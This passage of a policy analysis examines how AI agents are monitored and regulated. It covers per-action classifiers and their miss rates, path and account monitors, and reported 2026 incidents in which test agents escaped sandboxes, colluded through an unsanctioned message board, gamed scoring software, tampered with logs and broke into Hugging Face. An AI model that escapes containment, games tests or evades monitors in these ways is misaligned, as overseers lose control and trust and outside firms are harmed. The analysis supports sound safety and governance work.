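False alarms are a serious problem for any check on single actions, because nearly all actions are harmless. As an illustration, suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day and 10 of them are harmful. An automatic check catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

- harmful actions caught: 10 × 0.90 = 9
- false alarms: 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000

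Only about one alarm in 112 is real. If a person spends two minutes on each, the day's alarms take more than 33 hours to review, or a full working day for four people. After a morning of false alarms, a reviewer may well dismiss a real one.

A check that caught every harmful action would find only one more a day than the current check does. Reducing the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would spare the reviewers about 900 false alarms a day.

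False alarms also interrupt useful work. If each step of a harmless task has an independent 1% chance of setting one off, about 39% of 50-step tasks will be interrupted at least once (1 − 0.99^50). As with irreversible actions, the true share would be lower if the alarms clustered in the same tasks. Still, a clinic whose agent stopped in even a quarter of its tasks would be tempted to turn the check off.

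### How well people and software judge single actions

Claude Code users approved 93% of the agent's requests for permission, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97% by August 2026. These high approval rates alone don't show that users were careless, because most of the requests were presumably harmless.

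A study that Anthropic paid for gives better evidence. In it, 1,053 professional testers worked on coding tasks, and at one point in each session the researchers replaced an ordinary permission request with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automatic classifier, a model that decides whether to allow or block each action, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

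The testers had no projects of their own at stake, so they may have been less careful than developers usually are. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to make the classifier the default for most subscribers. But low stakes don't easily explain why the testers' refusal rate for dangerous commands fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

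People seem to pay more attention when they see several steps together. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, compared with 3% of its individual requests. Many of those users presumably wanted the work done differently, so the gap doesn't measure how well they spot danger. But it suggests that a duty to get a person's approval might achieve more if it applied to the whole plan rather than to each step.

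Anthropic has tested versions of the classifier in several ways, with quite different results.

| What Anthropic tested | Number of cases | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions in its employees' sessions | 10,000 | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
| Real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | 17% missed |
| Artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% missed |
| Dangerous commands in the study of testers | 1,053 | 11% missed |

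The 17% is probably the most relevant to everyday use, but it represents only about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic later had the safety company Apollo Research insert artificial attacks into real coding sessions, and used the results to improve the classifier. Its miss rate across the whole set of attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, the company in the illustration would get about 400 false alarms a day instead of 1,000, and roughly 18% of its harmless 50-step tasks would have at least one. Anthropic greatly reduces the work these alarms create by not sending most of them to a person. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way to finish the task. Claude Code asks the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. A law that required a person to review every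 flagged action would bring that work back. The drawback of Anthropic's approach is that an agent trying to do something harmful gets several attempts before anyone is told.

The classifier also judges each action in context, using the user's messages and the agent's tool calls up to that point. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations from its input so that the agent can't persuade it to approve something. Anthropic also removes whatever the tools returned, because web pages and files may contain hostile instructions. In the clinic, a classifier like this would see that the agent had opened Mrs Novak's file, but not what was in it.

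In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but was wrong about whether the user had consented to it. For example, a user might ask Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change without meaning that Claude could overwrite the project's shared history. Examining the command more closely would not settle whether the user consented, because that depends on what the user said earlier and meant by it.

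Other harms depend on where the agent runs a command. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of "make clean", a common command for removing temporary files. A file in each project defines what the command deletes, so it can remove easily rebuilt files in one project and erase the source code and its entire history in another. An approver that reads only the command can't tell which will happen.

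One proposed system first runs a command in a sealed environment and records what it does. A language model then compares the effects with what the user asked for, and the system either keeps the result or restores the earlier state. In a test on 682 coding tasks where the obvious way to do the work would cause harm, harm occurred in 6.7% of tasks with this system, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% with six existing systems. In a second test, where a harmless-looking command ran a tool that hid a harmful action, the rate was 7.8% with the new system and 35.3% to 94.1% with the existing ones. The new system wrongly blocked only 1.0% of otherwise identical tasks in which the tool was safe.

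These are large improvements, but they apply only to effects that a computer can reverse. The sealed environment has no internet connection, so an email or a payment can't be rehearsed in it. At PocketOS, a rehearsal would have shown that the agent was trying to contact the outside company that hosted the database, but not that the request would delete the database.

### Watching the path as it develops

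In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) compared a check on each individual step with a monitor that tracks the sequence of steps. They had Claude Sonnet carry out 40 simulated office and technical tasks several times each, 357 runs in total. Their monitor recorded the most sensitive data the agent had accessed, the most powerful kind of tool it had used and whether its actions could be undone. They used 285 of the runs to estimate how likely an agent in each state was to commit a violation within the next few steps.

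They tested it on the other 72 runs, of which 38 contained a violation.

| Monitor | Violations caught, out of 38 | Harmless runs wrongly flagged, out of 34 |
|---|---|---|
| Language model judging each step alone | 20 | 13 |
| The same model, shown the last three actions | 22 | 16 |
| Path monitor | 36 | 4 |

The path monitor also raised the alarm an average of 3.7 steps before the violation. However, the test has serious weaknesses as evidence for path-based rules. Dhodapkar and Pishori used much the same rules to label the runs as to build the monitor. Those rules were based mostly on which tools the agent used and how sensitive the files were, and couldn't show whether an agent had removed the customers' names before it sent an email.

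The type of task also largely predicted whether a run contained a violation. All 100 communication runs did, as did 80 of the 100 data-handling runs, but only 6 of the 157 technical runs. Flagging every communication and data task, without watching any steps, would have caught 180 of the 186 violations (97%) and wrongly flagged 20 of the 171 harmless runs (12%). The path monitor did no better. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the deployment matters than that following the path helps, although the step-by-step judge clearly did badly.

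A path monitor also needs to decide when to step in. *StepSafe* (2026) points out that monitors usually learn whether an action is unsafe, but not when the risk first becomes visible or which step is the last chance to prevent the harm. In the clinic, the risk appears when the agent opens Mrs Novak's file, and the last chance comes just before the email goes out. Stopping the agent at the file would prevent the leak but also stop it from booking her next visit.

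An agent's behaviour is easier to judge once the task is over, because every step can be reviewed, but *PreAct-Bench* (2026) argues that the harm has happened by then. It tests whether models can predict an unethical outcome from the steps before it, while each step still looks acceptable. The 1,000 test cases come from areas such as law, politics and cybersecurity. A monitor that did well on them could warn people earlier, but a duty to block an agent based on a prediction would sometimes stop people who had done nothing wrong.

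### Reviewing a whole account

Narayanan and Kapoor think harm is easiest to judge afterwards, across many requests. In *AI safety is not a model property*, they compare judging each request as it arrives with reviewing an account that may have made hundreds. The account reviewer has far more to go on, and may also have outside evidence, such as a propaganda campaign that used text from the model. A person has time to consider the case, and the risk of losing the account or being prosecuted may deter some people.

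At the same error rate, reviewing larger units also produces fewer false alarms. If the 100,000 daily actions in the illustration made up 2,000 tasks, one verdict per task with a 1% error rate would produce about 20 false alarms. If the tasks belonged to 200 accounts, one daily verdict per account would produce about two. The error rate may be higher for single actions, however, because those reviews have the least information to go on.

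The privacy cost grows with the amount of material under review. The clinic could divide up the work like this:

| Unit reviewed | Time of review | What the reviewer sees | What the clinic has to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Before the email goes out | The email and its address | Nothing once the check is over |
| Path | Before the email goes out, or after the task | The email and a record of the files the agent opened | At least a sensitivity score, and the files' contents if the reviewer has to compare them with the email |
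| Account | Days or weeks later | Everything the agent did in that time | Weeks of correspondence and medical information |

Kaptein and colleagues warn that a log of an agent's path contains the data the policies are meant to protect. They suggest storing the monitor's decisions separately from the log's contents, and opening the contents only to investigate an incident. Fewer staff could then read about Mrs Novak, though a thief who copied the full log would still get her diagnosis. A law that requires companies to review paths or accounts should probably also limit how long they may keep the records and who may read them.

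Privacy also limits what developers can learn. When Anthropic compared harmful actions in real sessions with and without its classifier, it used only accounts whose owners had given it permission to use their data. Those owners may differ from those who had not, and a clinic seems especially unlikely to give that permission.

Account reviews usually come too late to prevent a harm that happens once. They could lead the clinic to change its agent's permissions, but they can't recall the email about room 4. They are more useful against somebody who needs many attempts, like a fraudster writing to hundreds of people, because the company can close the account before most of the messages go out. When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2024, developers had published too little for anyone to know how well such monitoring worked. Outside testers have since found gaps in one leading laboratory's monitoring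 of its own agents.

A fraudster can also spread the work across several AI companies, as a money launderer can use several banks. Every bank sends its cash reports to FinCEN, which can combine them. To find the fraudster, the AI companies would have to share customer records, nearly all of them about people like the clinic's owner.

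## Agents that entered outside systems during tests in 2026

In the most serious incidents of 2026, developers were testing the agents responsible, so there were no customer accounts that anyone could review or close.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its newest models could attack software. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a more capable model that OpenAI had not yet released, according to City & State PA (2026). Each agent worked in its own sandbox, a computing environment meant to be sealed off from outside systems. Some of them reached the internet anyway and broke into the main database of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets.

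The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent* reports that OpenAI ran the test without the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber activity. Leaving them out makes sense because a test with them on would partly measure the classifiers, but it also removed a layer of protection just when the agents were trying hardest to break into systems.

OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. OpenAI could redact their report, but the researchers wrote that the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted (statement reproduced in beSpacific, 2026).

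One of the three, Greenblatt (2026), summarised their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Between July 7 and July 13, about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used a message board that OpenAI had not sanctioned. Within four hours they had a cheat that worked throughout the test. They then spent days working out how to make the scoring software accept it, and tried to tamper with logs. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. At least one agent judged that another was doing something malicious and refused to take part.

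OpenAI first reported that the agents broke in to steal the test's solutions, according to The Decoder. But the investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked. Hiding the answers better would not have removed that motive.

The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later.

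In an earlier escape, in May, OpenAI's models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. Soares (2026) writes in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the European Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file the report that the AI Act required on this incident.

### Anthropic, Google and Meta

On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had entered three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, Reuters). By September 9 it had disclosed a fourth case. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the instructions given to the models described the exercise as a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the real internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious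 package to a public software library.

Anthropic blamed the models' behavior as well as the configuration, because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

Google's case became public on September 18. Soares reports that in one of Google's cybersecurity tests, a Gemini model got into three real companies' systems. It had found information on the internet and guessed login details, which it treated as part of the exercise. CNN reported in August 2026 that a Meta model had also broken into another company's systems during testing.

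### Why the incidents are hard to classify

The EU's list of high-risk uses would not have covered any of these tests, even if the rules for those uses had been in force. Measuring a model's hacking ability isn't a listed use, and the developers hadn't supplied the systems to anyone.

Rules on the trained model fit better, but many of them, like SB 53's report on each new model, take effect at release, so they did not yet apply to OpenAI's unreleased model.

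Checking each action would have been difficult because breaking into computers was the assigned task. A command to attack a practice server may differ from one to attack Hugging Face only in the address, so a reviewer who judged commands by how aggressive they looked would have had to stop the whole test or allow all of it.

### Whether the EU's AI Act covers a test

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a developer puts a model on the market or into service. MLex (2026) reported in September that the hacking incidents had led lawmakers and lawyers to ask whether the EU should update the law.

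Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported, on October 14, that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) repeats that story's quotes from both sides of the legal dispute. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said the AI Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, and thought it "a bit of a stretch" to claim that a company puts an agent into service when the agent escapes.

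A Commission official, speaking anonymously, agreed that the Commission would not police testing itself. But the official considers the Act enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened when the attack on Hugging Face affected customers in Europe. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

Scannell's reading is closer to the wording, at least for a model that nobody outside the company has used. But it would, strangely, give the developer the fewest duties when its most capable model was least understood. If the exemption covered everything a developer does before release, the duties that the Commission counts from the start of the main training run would also have little effect until then.

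The Commission's case looks stronger for models that were already on sale. The exemption covers testing before a model reaches the market, so if GPT-5.6 Sol was available in Europe in July, a further test of it was arguably outside the exemption. That argument wouldn't apply to the unreleased model, and it may be hard to establish which model carried out which part of the attack.

The other ways around the exemption don't fit OpenAI's test well. Apollo Research has argued that the Act can apply to AI that a developer uses only internally, but that argument would suit an agent writing the company's own software better than a hacking test. The exemption also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory, with human participants and prior approval, and OpenAI's test reached the real world by accident.

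Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the AI Act is product legislation, focused on when a product enters the market. A related EU law on product liability lets manufacturers argue that a product left their control against their will. Gori asks whether that argument should be enough for an AI developer, or whether regulators should examine what the developer did to prevent the escape.

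The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, has so far only requested information. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily provided documents, but the office judged them insufficient. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that the office's first requests to developers covered security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of. Uuk reports that by late November the Commission had asked both companies for more information, including how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed.

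*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could begin in December or January. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the exemption. The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies.

Even if the Commission wins the argument, its strongest power may not help. It can restrict or recall a model on the EU market, but it can't recall one that nobody has released. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company could also say it had shut down the model involved and moved to another. Pandit suggests that regulators could restrict a model's access to the internet until its developer fixes the safety problems.

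### The lawsuits in California

California served a subpoena on OpenAI in September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), and sued the company on November 16. The suit relies on two general laws, neither of which required the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to show that OpenAI had put anything on the market. One bans unfair competition, which in California includes unlawful, unfair or misleading business practices. The other lets the authorities act against a public nuisance, broadly something that endangers or disturbs a whole community.

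Bonta's case is about how OpenAI ran its tests. California alleges that OpenAI knew its models could be destructive and deceptive, removed their safeguards for experiments, used a flawed test environment and missed earlier signs of escape. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict control and constant oversight. It wants penalties and a court order to change the company's practices.

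California says OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The state alleges that in one attack, agents gained administrator access to OpenAI's own systems. That count doesn't show how serious most of the cases were, and the state accuses OpenAI of refusing to provide the details needed to judge this.

OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*). The incidents at Anthropic, Google and Meta support the claim about other developers, but they don't show that OpenAI took reasonable care, since several companies can make the same mistake.

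Four non-profit groups have sued all four of those companies and SpaceX under the same unfair competition law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists further cases from press reports, including access to an Australian government health database, a false report to the Philadelphia police, and a way past the paywall on Georgia's vote-count data. A rule written only for hacking would miss the false police report, because it was a message rather than a break-in.

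### Laws that apply to the act itself

Some older laws apply to what an agent did, whatever stage its model had reached. Bot Mutiny reports that another non-profit has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law, and that OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. Laws against hacking generally apply only if a person accessed a computer knowingly and without permission. OpenAI's staff didn't know about the attack at the time, and a court may struggle to treat the agents' knowledge as the staff's. As with structuring at banks, a law about single acts is hard to apply when it depends on somebody's state of mind.

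Data protection law depends less on whether an agent is being tested or deployed. It applies when an organisation handles personal data, which may be just as private when an agent reads it during a test as when it reads it while working for a customer. In October the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the government's AI Security Institute about testing and deploying agents, according to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *AI代理自主性惹議 英國監管機構要求十大開發商強化數據保護* (2026).

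The ICO's director of technology regulation said that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). The ICO also asked organisations to submit evidence by November 20 on how they manage agents (Heaton, 2026, *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*). Heaton notes that responsibility under data protection law mostly falls on the business using an agent rather than the company that built it. When a developer tests its own agent, it is both the builder and the user.

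### Analysis: which duties would have prevented the harm

No court or regulator has ruled on what would have prevented these incidents, so any answer is an inference from the published facts.

Rules on the model would have led developers to identify the danger but not to contain it. The EU's Code of Practice already requires developers to assess the risk of cyberattacks, and OpenAI was carrying out such an assessment when its agents escaped. Requiring developers to test how well a model can hack will lead to more of these tests, which may be among the most dangerous things a developer does with a model. The law therefore needs to regulate test conditions as well as results.

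The duty to report incidents had a better chance of working. If OpenAI had reported the May escape promptly, the AI Office would have had some weeks to ask how the sandbox failed. The office might still not have acted in time, and it couldn't fine developers of these models until August 2.

A shutdown requirement would probably have done less. The AI Kill Switch Act, a proposed American law, would apply to models that cost at least $100 million to train, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. A kill switch would not have helped OpenAI during the attack, because nobody there knew that anything needed to be shut down.

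The most direct protection would have been a safety obligation covering the test environment. This is close to a deployment-based rule, because a test also puts a system to a particular use with particular tools and connections. Testing a model for dangerous abilities would trigger the obligation, whether or not the model was on the market. Safety rules for laboratories that handle dangerous viruses work in a similar way, because they apply even if nobody sells the virus.

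The right precaution differs between the incidents:

| Developer | How agents reached outside systems | A precaution that might have worked | How it could still fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A configuration mistake left the internet connected | Trying to open a public website from inside the sandbox before the test | Somebody changes the settings afterwards |
| OpenAI | Agents found a software flaw and broke out | An alarm on outgoing traffic, with staff ready to stop the test | Agents disable or avoid the alarm |
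| Google | The model found information online and guessed login details | A fixed list of machines it could contact | The list includes a real company by mistake |

Anthropic's mistake looks the easiest to prevent, since the check would take a few minutes. OpenAI's is the hardest, because the sandbox had a flaw that its builders presumably didn't know about, and the agents inside were good at finding flaws. No inspection can guarantee that a sandbox has no such flaw, so the developer also needs a way to notice an escape quickly.

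Checking the destination of outgoing actions, rather than their content, would have suited these cases unusually well. A developer knows in advance which practice machines its agents may attack, so a gateway outside the sandbox could block every other address without anyone having to decide whether a command was harmful. This would avoid most of the false alarms that are a drawback of action checks in ordinary work, where the retailer's assistant may have a good reason to write to an address it has never used before.

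The gateway is still software, however, and agents that can break out of a sandbox may be able to break through it too. It should run on separate equipment and cut the connection if it fails. Its records also have to be out of the agents' reach. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts that the investigators examined were false. A monitor relying on them to follow an agent's path could have approved a step based on events that never happened.

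Duties on the company are the hardest to assess, because OpenAI already had some. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI signed a binding agreement with California in 2025 that required security commitments and an internal committee to review each model's safety. SB 53, which also covers a developer's in-house use of its models, had been in force for six months. California alleges that OpenAI didn't follow its own policies either. If that is true, another written policy would have made little difference.

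SB 53 also focuses on catastrophes, and the break-in at Hugging Face seems to have been far smaller than that. A company could take seriously its duty to manage catastrophic risk and still give too little attention to a test that might damage one other firm.

A duty on companies would have been more useful if it had required them to act after each escape. According to The Decoder, METR proposes that AI companies systematically log such incidents and let independent investigators examine the most serious ones, or at least review the findings. A law could also bar a company from running a similar test again until someone outside the team has checked the repair. If that rule had been in force after May, OpenAI would have needed such a check on its sandbox before July.

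Such a rule would have to cover more than the largest developers. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro can attack real software and is free to download, so a security firm with ten employees can now run a hacking test. That firm would have no duties under SB 53, and its sandbox may well be less secure than OpenAI's.

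## Who can carry the duty and who can enforce it

A security firm with ten employees can easily check that its test environment has no internet connection. It would struggle to find out what a downloaded model might try there, because it didn't train the model and has no research staff. If a law required the firm to do both, the connection check would be a useful precaution, but the firm's report on the model would be full of guesses.

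### The cheapest preventer

Lawyers and economists often argue that a duty should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, an idea the legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). If a factory can fit a guard to a saw for €50, it makes little sense to rely on every worker never to slip. The cost of prevention includes finding out that the danger exists, which can be the largest expense when the product is an AI model.

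The retailer's lost €48,000 shows how to apply the principle. Suppose that one shop in 100 makes a mistaken payment of that size each year, so the average loss is €480 per shop. The other figures here are also invented:

| Precaution | Yearly cost per shop | Share of losses prevented | Saving after cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer trains the model to tell similar names apart | €10 | 50% | €230 |
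| The software firm compares the payee's account number with the invoice | €40 | 90% | €392 |
| The owner reads every large payment before it goes out | €30 | 70% | €306 |

The developer's fix costs the least, but the software firm's check prevents so much more loss that the firm should carry the duty. With that check running, the average remaining loss is €48. The owner's reading would then save at most about €34 and cost €30 in time, so a second duty on the owner would barely be worthwhile. For a harm that could kill thousands of people, even the small risk left after the first check might justify several more checks.

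The answer changes with the failure, because each party knows and controls different things.

| Party | Example | What it knows best | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The company that trained the model | Test results and faults that all its customers share | The weights and, unless it has published them, who may use the model |
| System builder | The software firm | How the model, instructions and tools fit together | Default limits and approval screens |
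| Deployer | The retailer | Its suppliers, its data and the cost of a mistake | Permissions, and whether to use the assistant at all |
| Tool supplier | The bank | What a request will do to the account | Which requests it accepts |
| User | An employee who types a request | What the request was supposed to mean | The wording, and any approval the assistant asks for |

According to Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI*, British regulators expect model providers to help with monitoring and emergency controls, system providers to adapt those controls to the setting, and deployers to oversee the agent while it works.

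The party best placed to prevent a harm may still try to pass the duty to someone else. Gardhouse and colleagues note that American software suppliers shifted the job of managing risk onto their customers, who often had little practical control over it. The office assistant's terms of service could easily make the retailer responsible for every payment, and a shop with a dozen employees can't negotiate those terms. If the law wants the software firm to build the check, it probably has to stop the firm from transferring that duty by contract.

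### Many hands

When several companies contribute to an accident, each may have a reasonable case that it wasn't at fault. Gardhouse and colleagues call this the many-hands problem. Knowledge, control and responsibility are so spread out that no company sees the whole risk or has to answer for it.

The deletion at PocketOS involved four companies: Anthropic trained the model, Cursor built the coding agent, PocketOS used it, and Railway hosted the data. Anthropic could not have seen PocketOS's overly broad access token in its tests, and Railway had no control over which agent its customer used.

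This also makes accidents harder to report. The EU's AI Act requires providers to report a serious incident when they can establish a causal link to their model or high-risk system. If a model, a tool and a setting combined to cause the harm, each company might honestly conclude that the main cause lay elsewhere. The cause would be even harder to find if agents from different companies were working together.

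Tool suppliers are the hardest group to fit into the Act. The Act assigns duties to providers of models, providers of systems and deployers, but the company behind a database or an email service is often none of these. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that the Act reaches such suppliers mainly through their contracts with providers of high-risk systems. The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for these contracts. The office assistant isn't high-risk, so these contract rules don't cover its tool suppliers.

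They still have other legal duties. The bank must follow payment law, for example, and Railway must keep the promises in its customer contracts. Extending AI duties to everyone whose software an agent might use would cover much of the software industry. A narrower rule could require confirmation on a separate device before a service erases a customer's live data. The supplier wouldn't need to know whether a person or an agent had sent the request, and the rule would also protect people from their own mistakes.

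### What a regulator can check

Regulators have the fewest companies to watch when duties attach to models. Gardhouse and colleagues count 24 providers that have signed the EU's Code of Practice, with Meta the most prominent provider that hasn't. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

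The European Commission's AI Office has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to an official reply to a member of the European Parliament that Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Other counts are similar. Stan reported 36 people in the evaluation unit in late July, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a *New York Times* figure from September of about 40 in the safety unit.

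Forty people might be enough to read two dozen providers' reports, but that is a small staff for repeating their tests. Gardhouse and colleagues counted about 30 staff at METR, which concentrates on the dangers of agents, and report that the independent experts who led the drafting of the Code wanted 100 people in the safety unit. Low pay makes it hard for the unit to grow. Senior technical jobs at the AI Office pay $52,000 to $109,000 a year, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at Britain's AI Security Institute and $200,000 to $340,000 for technical roles at METR. It is also unclear where the office will get the computing power to test the largest models.

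More staff wouldn't solve every problem. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that developers still partly decide for themselves what "safe" means and when they have tested enough. An inspector could confirm that a company followed its own procedure but not whether a stricter company would have kept testing. Lena proposes a public list of the types of choices involved, so that each developer would have to show what it decided. Hungary has proposed stationing EU safety teams inside the companies, which would give inspectors a much better view but might also lead them to share the company's assumptions.

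There are far more deployments than models. National authorities will enforce most of the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems. They will be able to inspect premises without notice and, under certain conditions, examine source code. A German draft law from 2025 proposed 100 staff for the national body. If 60 of them worked as inspectors in pairs and each inspection took a week, they could do about 1,400 inspections in a 46-week working year. If 50,000 companies used high-risk systems (an invented figure), each could expect an inspection about once every 36 years.

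The inspectors would therefore have to rely on complaints and on the companies' own classifications. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which experts examined 106 uses of AI and found that nearly 40% didn't clearly fit any of the Act's risk classes. The Commission's later draft guidelines should reduce that share, but a small company without a lawyer may still choose the wrong class in good faith.

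No regulator could read enough individual actions to be useful. If 10,000 companies each ran agents that took 100,000 actions a day, the total would be a billion actions daily. Only software can check that many, so a regulator would have to inspect the software. The regulator could, for instance, send a dummy payment of €6,000 through the office assistant and see whether the owner gets an approval request on their phone.

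Thousands of shops may use the same assistant with the same check on its actions, so a regulator could learn something about all of them from one test. The test wouldn't show whether a particular shop had turned the check off, so the software firm would also need to report changes to the setting or prevent them. An action-based duty may therefore be easier to enforce than a deployment-based one if it falls on the few firms that build the checks rather than on every shop.

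### When anyone can run the model

Publishing a model's weights weakens each kind of duty to a different degree. A duty on the developer has to take effect before release, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards.

Duties on deployments work better for ordinary organisations. A hospital that runs a downloaded model on its own computers still has an address, a budget and a regulator. Meeting those duties is harder, though, because no developer is watching for misuse or correcting faults. The duties are also hard to enforce against a fraudster who runs the same model in a rented flat and never registers with a regulator.

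How well a duty on actions works depends on who runs the check. A fraudster can delete a permission list from an agent's software in a few minutes, but the bank's rule against large transfers to new payees will still apply. Similarly, a laboratory supplier that makes DNA to order can refuse a dangerous sequence, whichever model helped to design it. When anyone can run a model, the most dependable checks are therefore the ones run by tool suppliers, a group that the EU's AI Act mostly leaves out.

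This defence is also limited, because an agent that finds a flaw in an old hospital server doesn't need to place an order or ask a bank for anything. The hospital can repair the server, but it may not hear about the flaw before the attacker does.

### Liability after the harm

Courts can fill some of the gaps that regulators leave, since an injured person doesn't need an inspection programme to bring a claim. The threat of lawsuits can also persuade companies to take precautions that no rule specifies.

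It is fairly clear that British regulators hold companies responsible for obeying the law when they use agents. DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) explains how existing law applies to personal AI agents. It is a joint statement, dated October 30, by the four British regulators responsible for competition and consumer protection, finance, data protection and communications. They had already said in an earlier paper that an organisation stays just as responsible for obeying the law however autonomous its agent is. According to Digital Watch, none of them will accept "my agent did it" as a defence.

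The principle can be hard to apply. The same paper, DRCF's *The future of agentic AI*, warns that customers may find it difficult to contest an agent's decision to deny a refund if nobody can see how the agent reached it. A company that can't explain its agent's decisions may break consumer, contract or data protection law without realising. The regulators also accept, in a passage quoted by the law firm Wiggin, that cascading errors among several agents "may make it harder to establish responsibility".

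Personal agents change who needs protecting, because the person giving instructions may be a parent booking a holiday, who can hardly carry the duties of a business. Meta launched an agent called Muse in Britain on November 24, and the competition regulator said the same day that ordinary consumer law applied to it. Meta must describe the product clearly, leave out no key information and offer fair terms (CMA, 2026). Meta supplies the agent and also develops its own models, so it has fewer other companies to blame.

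Zweifel-Keegan writes in *A view from DC* that US consumer protection law also covers what a company's agents do, though criminal hacking law may not go as far. The law is harder to apply to people who make general-purpose tools. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission penalised Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake customer reviews. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the commission, dissented, arguing that punishing a developer because others could misuse a general-purpose tool stretched the agency's powers and could discourage innovation.

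Rossini sees the most serious remaining gaps in the liability of model developers. The payment to Harbour Tiles suggests why a claim against a developer would be difficult. The shop has no contract with the developer, and it would have to show that the developer had done something wrong even though the model might choose the right payee 1,999 times out of 2,000. Courts in many countries are also reluctant to award damages for carelessness that costs a stranger money but causes no injury or property damage.

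The EU's new product liability law, which member countries have until December 9, 2026 to adopt, treats software as a product. People can claim for injuries or damage to private property without proving that the manufacturer was careless. The law doesn't cover a business's lost money, so it wouldn't help the shop. The Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argues that AI liability has been neglected since the Commission's current term began. Uuk reports that other members have proposed adding liability rules to the AI Act.

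Even liability rules that favor victims would work poorly for the largest harms. If the ten-person security firm caused €100 million of damage and had €2 million in assets and insurance, its victims could recover at most 2% of their losses. The firm would also have little financial reason to take extra precautions against accidents worse than €2 million, because it couldn't lose more than it had. This is a good reason to require precautions against the dangers that frontier models may pose, and to rely more on the courts for smaller harms such as mistaken refunds.

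### Connecting the duties

Several proposals would help companies and regulators share what they know. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) centers on a national register of the most advanced models, an idea Hadfield first proposed with two colleagues in 2023. Developers would tell the government, in confidence, how much computing power and data they used, where the data came from, which tests they ran and what dangers they knew about. The register wouldn't require them to meet any safety standard.

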